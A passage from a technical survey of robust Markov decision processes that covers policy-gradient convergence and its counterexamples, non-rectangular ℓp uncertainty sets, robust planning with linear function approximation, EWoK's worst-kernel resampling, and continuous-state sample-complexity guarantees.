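| State 1 | 1 | State 1 | State 2 |
| State 1 | 2 | Costly state | State 1 |
| State 2 | 1 | State 1 | State 2 |
| State 2 | 2 | State 2 | Costly state |
| Costly state | Either | State 2 | State 1 |

Always taking action 1 avoids the costly state except when the run starts there, so the cost is 0.1 under either kernel, and no policy can do better. Always taking action 2 costs 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505, because one of the two ordinary states then leads straight to the costly state.

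Suppose a policy that always takes action 2 starts to take action 1 in state 1 with a small probability x. Under kernel A, this delays the charge slightly, and the cost falls by about 0.04x. Under kernel B, the policy could stay in state 1 for free, but action 1 leads out of it towards the charge, so the cost rises by about 7.3x. The worst case therefore gets worse. A small change in state 2 has the same effect with the kernels swapped, and changing both states at once raises the cost under both kernels. Kitamura and colleagues proved that descent from this policy with a small step size η never changes any action probability by more than 3η. The cost stays near 0.505, although 0.1 is attainable.

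The general problem is hard for any algorithm, not only for gradient methods. For finite sets of kernels, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard, although evaluating a policy and its gradient is easy. At γ = 0.9, the hardness result holds for any error tolerance below about 3.6, on a scale where the highest possible cost is 10.

### When convergence does hold

The policy gets stuck because the two worst kernels disagree about which way to move. Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions that rule this out, and either is enough if every state has a positive starting probability:

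- **Unique worst kernel:** each policy has only one worst transition kernel.
- **Robust action values:** among the models that are worst for a policy, one gives every action in every state a cost at least as high as the others do.

Either condition restores gradient dominance, with the same constant as in an ordinary MDP. The number of updates is again on the order of 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε for an ordinary MDP. The bound contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.9, so it is of little use for estimating actual running time.

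All (s,a)-rectangular sets satisfy the condition on action values, because the adversary can choose the worst case for every action independently. RPG's convergence guarantee therefore applies to them. For s-rectangular sets, Kitamura and colleagues conjecture convergence but list it as an open problem. They give an s-rectangular example that has gradient dominance but meets neither condition. The open problem concerns only gradient methods, since Grand-Clément explains that adapted fixed-point algorithms can solve s-rectangular problems.

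Most s-rectangular ℓp balls seem to meet the conditions. This is an inference from Kitamura and colleagues' proof, not a published result, and it assumes that every kernel in the ball is valid. In each state, a worst kernel must minimize the policy's expected next-state value, which is a linear function of the transition probabilities. For 1 < p < ∞, the surface of the ball has no flat parts, so the worst kernel is unique unless all states have the same value. If they do, transitions make no difference, and all the worst kernels give the same action values, which satisfies the other condition. Different policies can satisfy different conditions because the proof treats each policy separately.

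For p = ∞, the limit on the largest single change applies to each action separately, so the ball is (s,a)-rectangular and already covered, which leaves only p = 1. If a policy takes its two most likely actions equally often, the adversary can use its whole ℓ1 budget on either one, and a different action is better under each of the two resulting kernels. Optimal policies for ℓ1 balls often split probability equally among the top actions, so these ties occur at the policies the planner is looking for. The s-rectangular ℓ1 ball, which Kumar and colleagues used in their main timing comparison, therefore remains an open case.

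Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) acknowledge the counterexample in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* and base their convergence proof on separate assumptions about smoothness and about how much the kernel can change between the adversary's updates.

### Uncertainty that links states

Rectangular sets let the adversary make large changes in every state at once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the adversary a single budget β for the whole kernel. For p = 2, the resulting uncertainty set is a ball, and the fraction it fills of the smallest rectangular set around it shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows.

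Their method relies on the fact that any way of dividing the budget among states and actions defines an (s,a)-rectangular ball. The full set is the union of all these balls, so its worst kernel is also a rank-one change from the nominal one. The worst-case return is the nominal return minus

max over b and k of γ⟨k, v⟩⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩)

Here b is the division of the budget, averaged over the policy's actions. The vector k is the direction of the change; its entries sum to zero and its p-norm is at most 1. The values v and visitation frequencies d are the nominal ones, and v_b is the value function with b as the reward. The adversary gains by putting its budget where the policy goes often and by steering the policy towards low-value states.

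A binary search finds the maximum penalty by testing whether some b and k can exceed each candidate value. For p = 2, each test requires maximizing ‖Ax‖₂ over vectors x with no negative entries and length at most β, where the matrix A depends on the candidate value. Kumar and colleagues do this with an eigenvalue method that takes on the order of S³A³ operations. With 100 states and 20 actions, that is 8 billion operations per test, 40,000 times as many as an ordinary Bellman sweep takes.

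The eigenvalue method is also approximate. It always reaches at least 71% of the true maximum. In a test with 100 dimensions, it reached 16.44 and a general optimizer reached 17.19, but the eigenvalue method was about 280 times faster. Underestimating the maximum makes the penalty too small and the computed worst-case return too high. This is more serious than the error in the rectangular penalty, which can only make the guarantee too cautious.

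The paper argues that the usual NP-hardness result doesn't apply to these balls because its proof needs many linear constraints and a ball has only one. That is a reason to doubt that the problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that it's easy. The paper also claims that gradient ascent finds a near-optimal policy in a number of iterations on the order of 1/ε⁸. The proof of this claim uses Wang, Ho and Petrik's general guarantee, so it fails too. The argument for a unique worst kernel doesn't help here, because the budget is shared across states and the adversary's problem therefore no longer splits into a linear problem for each state.

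## What can be done when there are too many states to list?

The penalties and gradient formulas described above need a value for every state, so they cannot be used for a warehouse with ten billion states. Mannor's group had worked on this problem years before deriving the penalties. In *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014) described their method as, to the best of their knowledge, "the first attempt to scale up the robust MDP paradigm". Their planner is given the uncertainty set, which is (s,a)-rectangular, but uses only a sample of the states.

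### Values from features

Linear function approximation describes each state s by a short list of k numbers, its features φ(s), and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·w. For the warehouse, the features might include the total stock and the number of products about to run out. The planner then has to find only k weights, which are the same for all states. This loses some accuracy, because most value functions are not exactly a weighted sum of a few features.

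For the same reason, a Bellman update usually produces values that no choice of weights can match. The planner therefore follows each update with a projection, which picks the weights that come closest to the updated values. Closeness here means squared error, with each state counted according to how often an exploration policy visits it. The aim is to find weights that an update followed by a projection leaves unchanged:

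Φw = Π T(Φw)

In this projected robust Bellman equation, Φ is the table of features with one row per state, T is the robust Bellman update for a fixed policy, and Π is the projection. In an ordinary MDP, T is linear, so the equation is a system of k linear equations that can be solved directly. The robust T contains a minimum over kernels, and the minimizing kernel changes with w, so the equation is nonlinear. Tamar and colleagues solve it by repeatedly applying the update and then the projection.

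They estimate each round from a simulated run through states s₁, …, s_N:

w ← [ Σₜ φ(sₜ)φ(sₜ)ᵀ ]⁻¹ Σₜ φ(sₜ) [ r(sₜ) + γσₜ(w) ]

The reward in state sₜ is r(sₜ), and σₜ(w) is the lowest expected next-state value that the uncertainty set allows from sₜ. The algorithm finds σₜ(w) by solving one inner problem for each sampled state. The rest is ordinary least-squares regression, and the algorithm needs to invert the k × k matrix in the first bracket only once.

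The inner problems stay small if each state has few possible next states. With 10,000 sampled states, 20 possible next states for each and 50 features, a round takes about 10 million multiplications, however many states the warehouse has. If the next state is continuous, Tamar and colleagues describe the uncertainty by a family of distributions with a few unknown parameters. They draw samples from one reference distribution and reweight them for each candidate distribution in the family.

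The algorithm for finding a good policy uses features of state-action pairs instead of features of states. It runs a few rounds to evaluate the current policy, switches to the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and repeats.

### When does the iteration converge?

The update and the projection control different kinds of error. A robust update shrinks the largest error in any state by the factor γ. The projection never increases the visit-weighted squared error, but it can increase the largest one, so errors can grow when the two alternate. Tamar and colleagues rule this out with a condition on exploration. For some constant β < 1 (not the radius β of earlier sections), every kernel P in the uncertainty set must satisfy

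γ P(s′|s, π(s)) ≤ β P̂(s′|s, π̂(s)) for all states s and s′

where π is the policy under evaluation, π̂ is the exploration policy and P̂ is the kernel that generates the simulated run. Each round then shrinks the visit-weighted error by at least the factor β, and the weights converge to a unique solution.

This condition is strict. With γ = 0.98 and an exploration probability of 0.5, every admissible probability must be below 0.511. If a state has two possible successors, both probabilities must therefore lie between about 0.49 and 0.51. Estimating them with a 95% confidence interval that narrow requires roughly 9,200 observed transitions from that state.

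A two-state example, adapted from a standard one in ordinary reinforcement learning, shows what can go wrong. There are no rewards, so all true values are zero. The only feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so a weight of w gives estimated values of w and 2w. Exploration moves to each state with probability 0.5, while the adversary chooses the probability p of moving to state 2. If w is negative, state 2 looks worse, so the adversary picks the largest p allowed. Each round then multiplies w by 0.6γ(1 + p).

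With γ = 0.98 and p between 0.2 and 0.8, the factor is 1.06, and the estimate diverges to minus infinity if w starts negative. If w starts positive, the adversary picks p = 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to zero. With p between 0.4 and 0.6, the factor is 0.94 and the method converges from a positive or negative w, even though 0.6 breaks the condition. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

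The condition doesn't apply to transitions that end the process, and certain features, such as non-overlapping tiles that give nearby states the same value, guarantee convergence without it. But *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013), an earlier version of the work, reports that the iteration may diverge even if the condition fails at only one state and the planner stores that state's exact value.

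Tamar and colleagues also show that, for a fixed policy, the visit-weighted error is at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the best fit the features allow. Summing the condition over next states shows that β is at least γ in a process that never ends, so this factor is at least 50 at γ = 0.98. For policy iteration, if every evaluation is within δ of the true robust value in every state, the policies eventually come within 2γδ/(1 − γ)² of the optimum, which is 4,900δ at γ = 0.98. The first bound doesn't provide this δ, because it limits an average error rather than the largest one.

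### Trading options

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on American options, which the owner can exercise at any time up to a deadline. A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed strike price, and a call option gives the right to buy at that price. In each period the owner knows the current price and the time, and decides whether to exercise the option or keep it. The price rises by a fixed factor with probability p and otherwise falls by another fixed factor.

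The trader doesn't know p. In each of 100 independent runs, the researchers estimated p from simulated price histories and computed a 95% confidence interval. The nominal policy used the estimate, and the robust policy used the worst p in the interval. The researchers then tested both policies on new price histories from the true model.

For a put with its strike at the initial price, the robust policy had fewer very low payoffs but also fewer high ones. In the second scenario, the trader held a put with a strike below the initial price and a call with a strike above it, and the robust policy was much less likely to lose the whole investment. The third scenario used the same options, but the true p depended on the price, while both policies still assumed a constant p. The robust policy did better across the whole range of payoffs. The 2013 experiments, which covered a single put, also varied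 the amount of data and the confidence level. The robust policy's gains in bad outcomes and its losses in good ones both grew with the uncertainty.

The discount factor was 0.98 and the uncertainty set was large, so the experiments severely violated the exploration condition. The method still converged, which is encouraging, but every option expires at a fixed deadline, so the result is weak evidence about processes that run indefinitely.

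The main experiments also don't show that the method can handle a huge number of states. From a given starting price, the price after t moves depends only on how many of them were rises, so it can take just t + 1 values. A small table would have been enough to compute the exact robust policy. Tamar and colleagues report similar results for a model with continuous price changes, where no such table is available.

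### Learning without a model

Later work dropped the requirement that the planner know the transition probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017), the learner observes transitions from a simulator and knows the shape of the uncertainty set, but not the nominal probabilities at its centre. Because the learner can't tell when a probability reaches zero, the method lets the adversary push probabilities below zero, as the ℓp penalties later did.

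Roy and colleagues kept a version of the exploration condition for linear features. If the learner's uncertainty set differs from the true one, their convergence theorem also requires a discount factor below about 0.71, which is too low for most planning problems. They added gradient methods that don't need the exploration condition but guarantee only a local minimum of the error in the projected equation.

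In *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2020) developed a robust version of least-squares policy iteration. They bounded the final policy's error in a visit-weighted norm, which Tamar and colleagues had left to future work. Their convergence theorem requires β, and therefore γ, to be below ½. They report that in tests on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm still learned robust policies when they violated this requirement.

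### Training in an estimated worst case

Mannor returned to large state spaces with Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*. Their method, EWoK ("estimating the worst kernel"), changes the simulator but not the learning algorithm. It generates training runs from an approximate worst kernel, so the learner doesn't need the correction to visitation frequencies that makes the 2023 policy gradient hard to estimate.

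EWoK starts from a formula for the worst kernel when the uncertainty set limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal kernel P:

P_worst(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a) · exp( −(v(s′) − ω)/κ )

Here v is the robust value function, and ω is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature κ depends on the radius of the set, and a smaller κ means a stronger adversary. This formula multiplies instead of subtracting, so unlike the formula for ℓp balls, it can't produce negative probabilities.

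In the earlier example, the three next states have values 10, 6 and 2 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With κ = 10, the worst-case probabilities are 0.359, 0.321 and 0.320, and the expected value falls from 7.2 to 6.16. This corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.053.

A learner can sample from this distribution without knowing P. At each step, EWoK draws N possible next states from the simulator for the same state and action. It then picks one with probability proportional to exp(−v(s′)/κ), where v is the learner's current value estimate, and continues the run from there. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the resulting data.

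Wang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, alternating between exact values and the corresponding worst kernel shrinks the error by the factor γ each round. The proof doesn't cover neural-network estimates or a finite N. Resampling can make a next state at most N times as likely as before, so rare disasters remain rare in training. The practical version uses the same κ everywhere, but a fixed radius would require a different κ for each state and action, so the effective radius varies. The trained policy has no guaranteed worst-case return.

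The first test was a small grid with a cliff, where the agent sometimes slips sideways or backwards. With N = 5, EWoK learned a policy close to the exact robust one, which keeps away from the edge. The larger tests used Cartpole, which is the pole-balancing task, and Walker, a simulated two-legged figure that has to stand, walk or run using 24 measurements and 6 controls. Agents trained at one setting and then faced changes to one quantity at a time:

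| Task | Quantity changed | Value in training | Range in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Noise in cart position (standard deviation) | 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Cartpole | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.15 to 3 |
| Cartpole | Pole length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Cartpole | Cart mass | 1 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Cartpole | Gravity | 9.8 | 0.1 to 30 |
| Walker | Average noise in the controls | 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Walker | Joint damping | 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 |
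| Walker | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

Wang and colleagues combined EWoK with two standard algorithms on each task (Double DQN and PPO on Cartpole, SAC and TD3 on Walker) and repeated the training 5 to 40 times. They present the scores as curves rather than a table. On Cartpole, EWoK scored higher than the unmodified algorithms when conditions differed from training. It also scored higher than domain randomization, which varies the relevant quantity during training and so uses information that is unavailable to EWoK. On Walker, EWoK clearly outperformed the unmodified algorithms under control noise and generally did better when the body changed. In the running task, it scored lower than the unmodified algorithms under the original conditions, as robust methods usually do.

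These changes don't correspond to a KL uncertainty set. The tests therefore measure how well the policies perform under plausible changes, not their return under the worst kernel in a set.

EWoK added only about an hour to a Walker run, even though it drew 10 next states per step. Runs took about 6 hours instead of 5 with SAC, and 7 instead of 6 with TD3. The kind of simulator it needs is a bigger obstacle. The simulator has to return to the same state and try the same action again, which a physical robot can't do. Its transitions also have to be random, because EWoK can't usefully choose among N identical next states, so the researchers added noise to both tasks. They suggest replacing the simulator with a learned model of the environment.

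### A guarantee for continuous states

The 2014 convergence proof relies on a restrictive exploration condition that EWoK's uncertainty sets can violate. A KL ball of radius 0.01 lets the adversary raise a probability from 0.001 to 0.008. With γ = 0.98 and exploration in the nominal model, the condition allows an increase of only 2%. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, point out that for sets based on such divergences, the condition can fail at any discount factor. They replace it with a restriction on the uncertainty set.

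The planner lists K transition kernels, and in each state the adversary chooses a weighted mixture of them. In an inventory problem, the kernels might represent low, normal and peak demand. The algorithm holds the adversary's weights fixed while it estimates the policy's values from simulated transitions, then shifts the weights towards the kernels with the worst outcomes, and repeats. With the weights fixed, the Bellman update contains no minimum and is linear. The simulated transitions also come from the same mixture that the algorithm is evaluating, so the mismatch that makes the exploration condition necessary doesn't arise.

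Li and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, both for evaluating a policy and for finding a near-optimal one. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples. No method can improve on this rate even in an ordinary MDP. They assumed that the starting state soon has little effect on the simulated process, but they needed no special limit on the discount factor or the size of the uncertainty set.

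The features still limit accuracy. The evaluation guarantee holds only when ε is at least 8/(1 − γ) times the largest approximation error over all policies and adversaries, which is 400 times that error at γ = 0.98. The planner also needs a simulator for each of the K kernels. If the unknown quantity is continuous, such as the wind acting on a drone, the planner can sample K values, and under smoothness assumptions the resulting error shrinks as 1/√K. A general ℓp or KL ball around a nominal kernel is not a mixture of finitely many kernels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.
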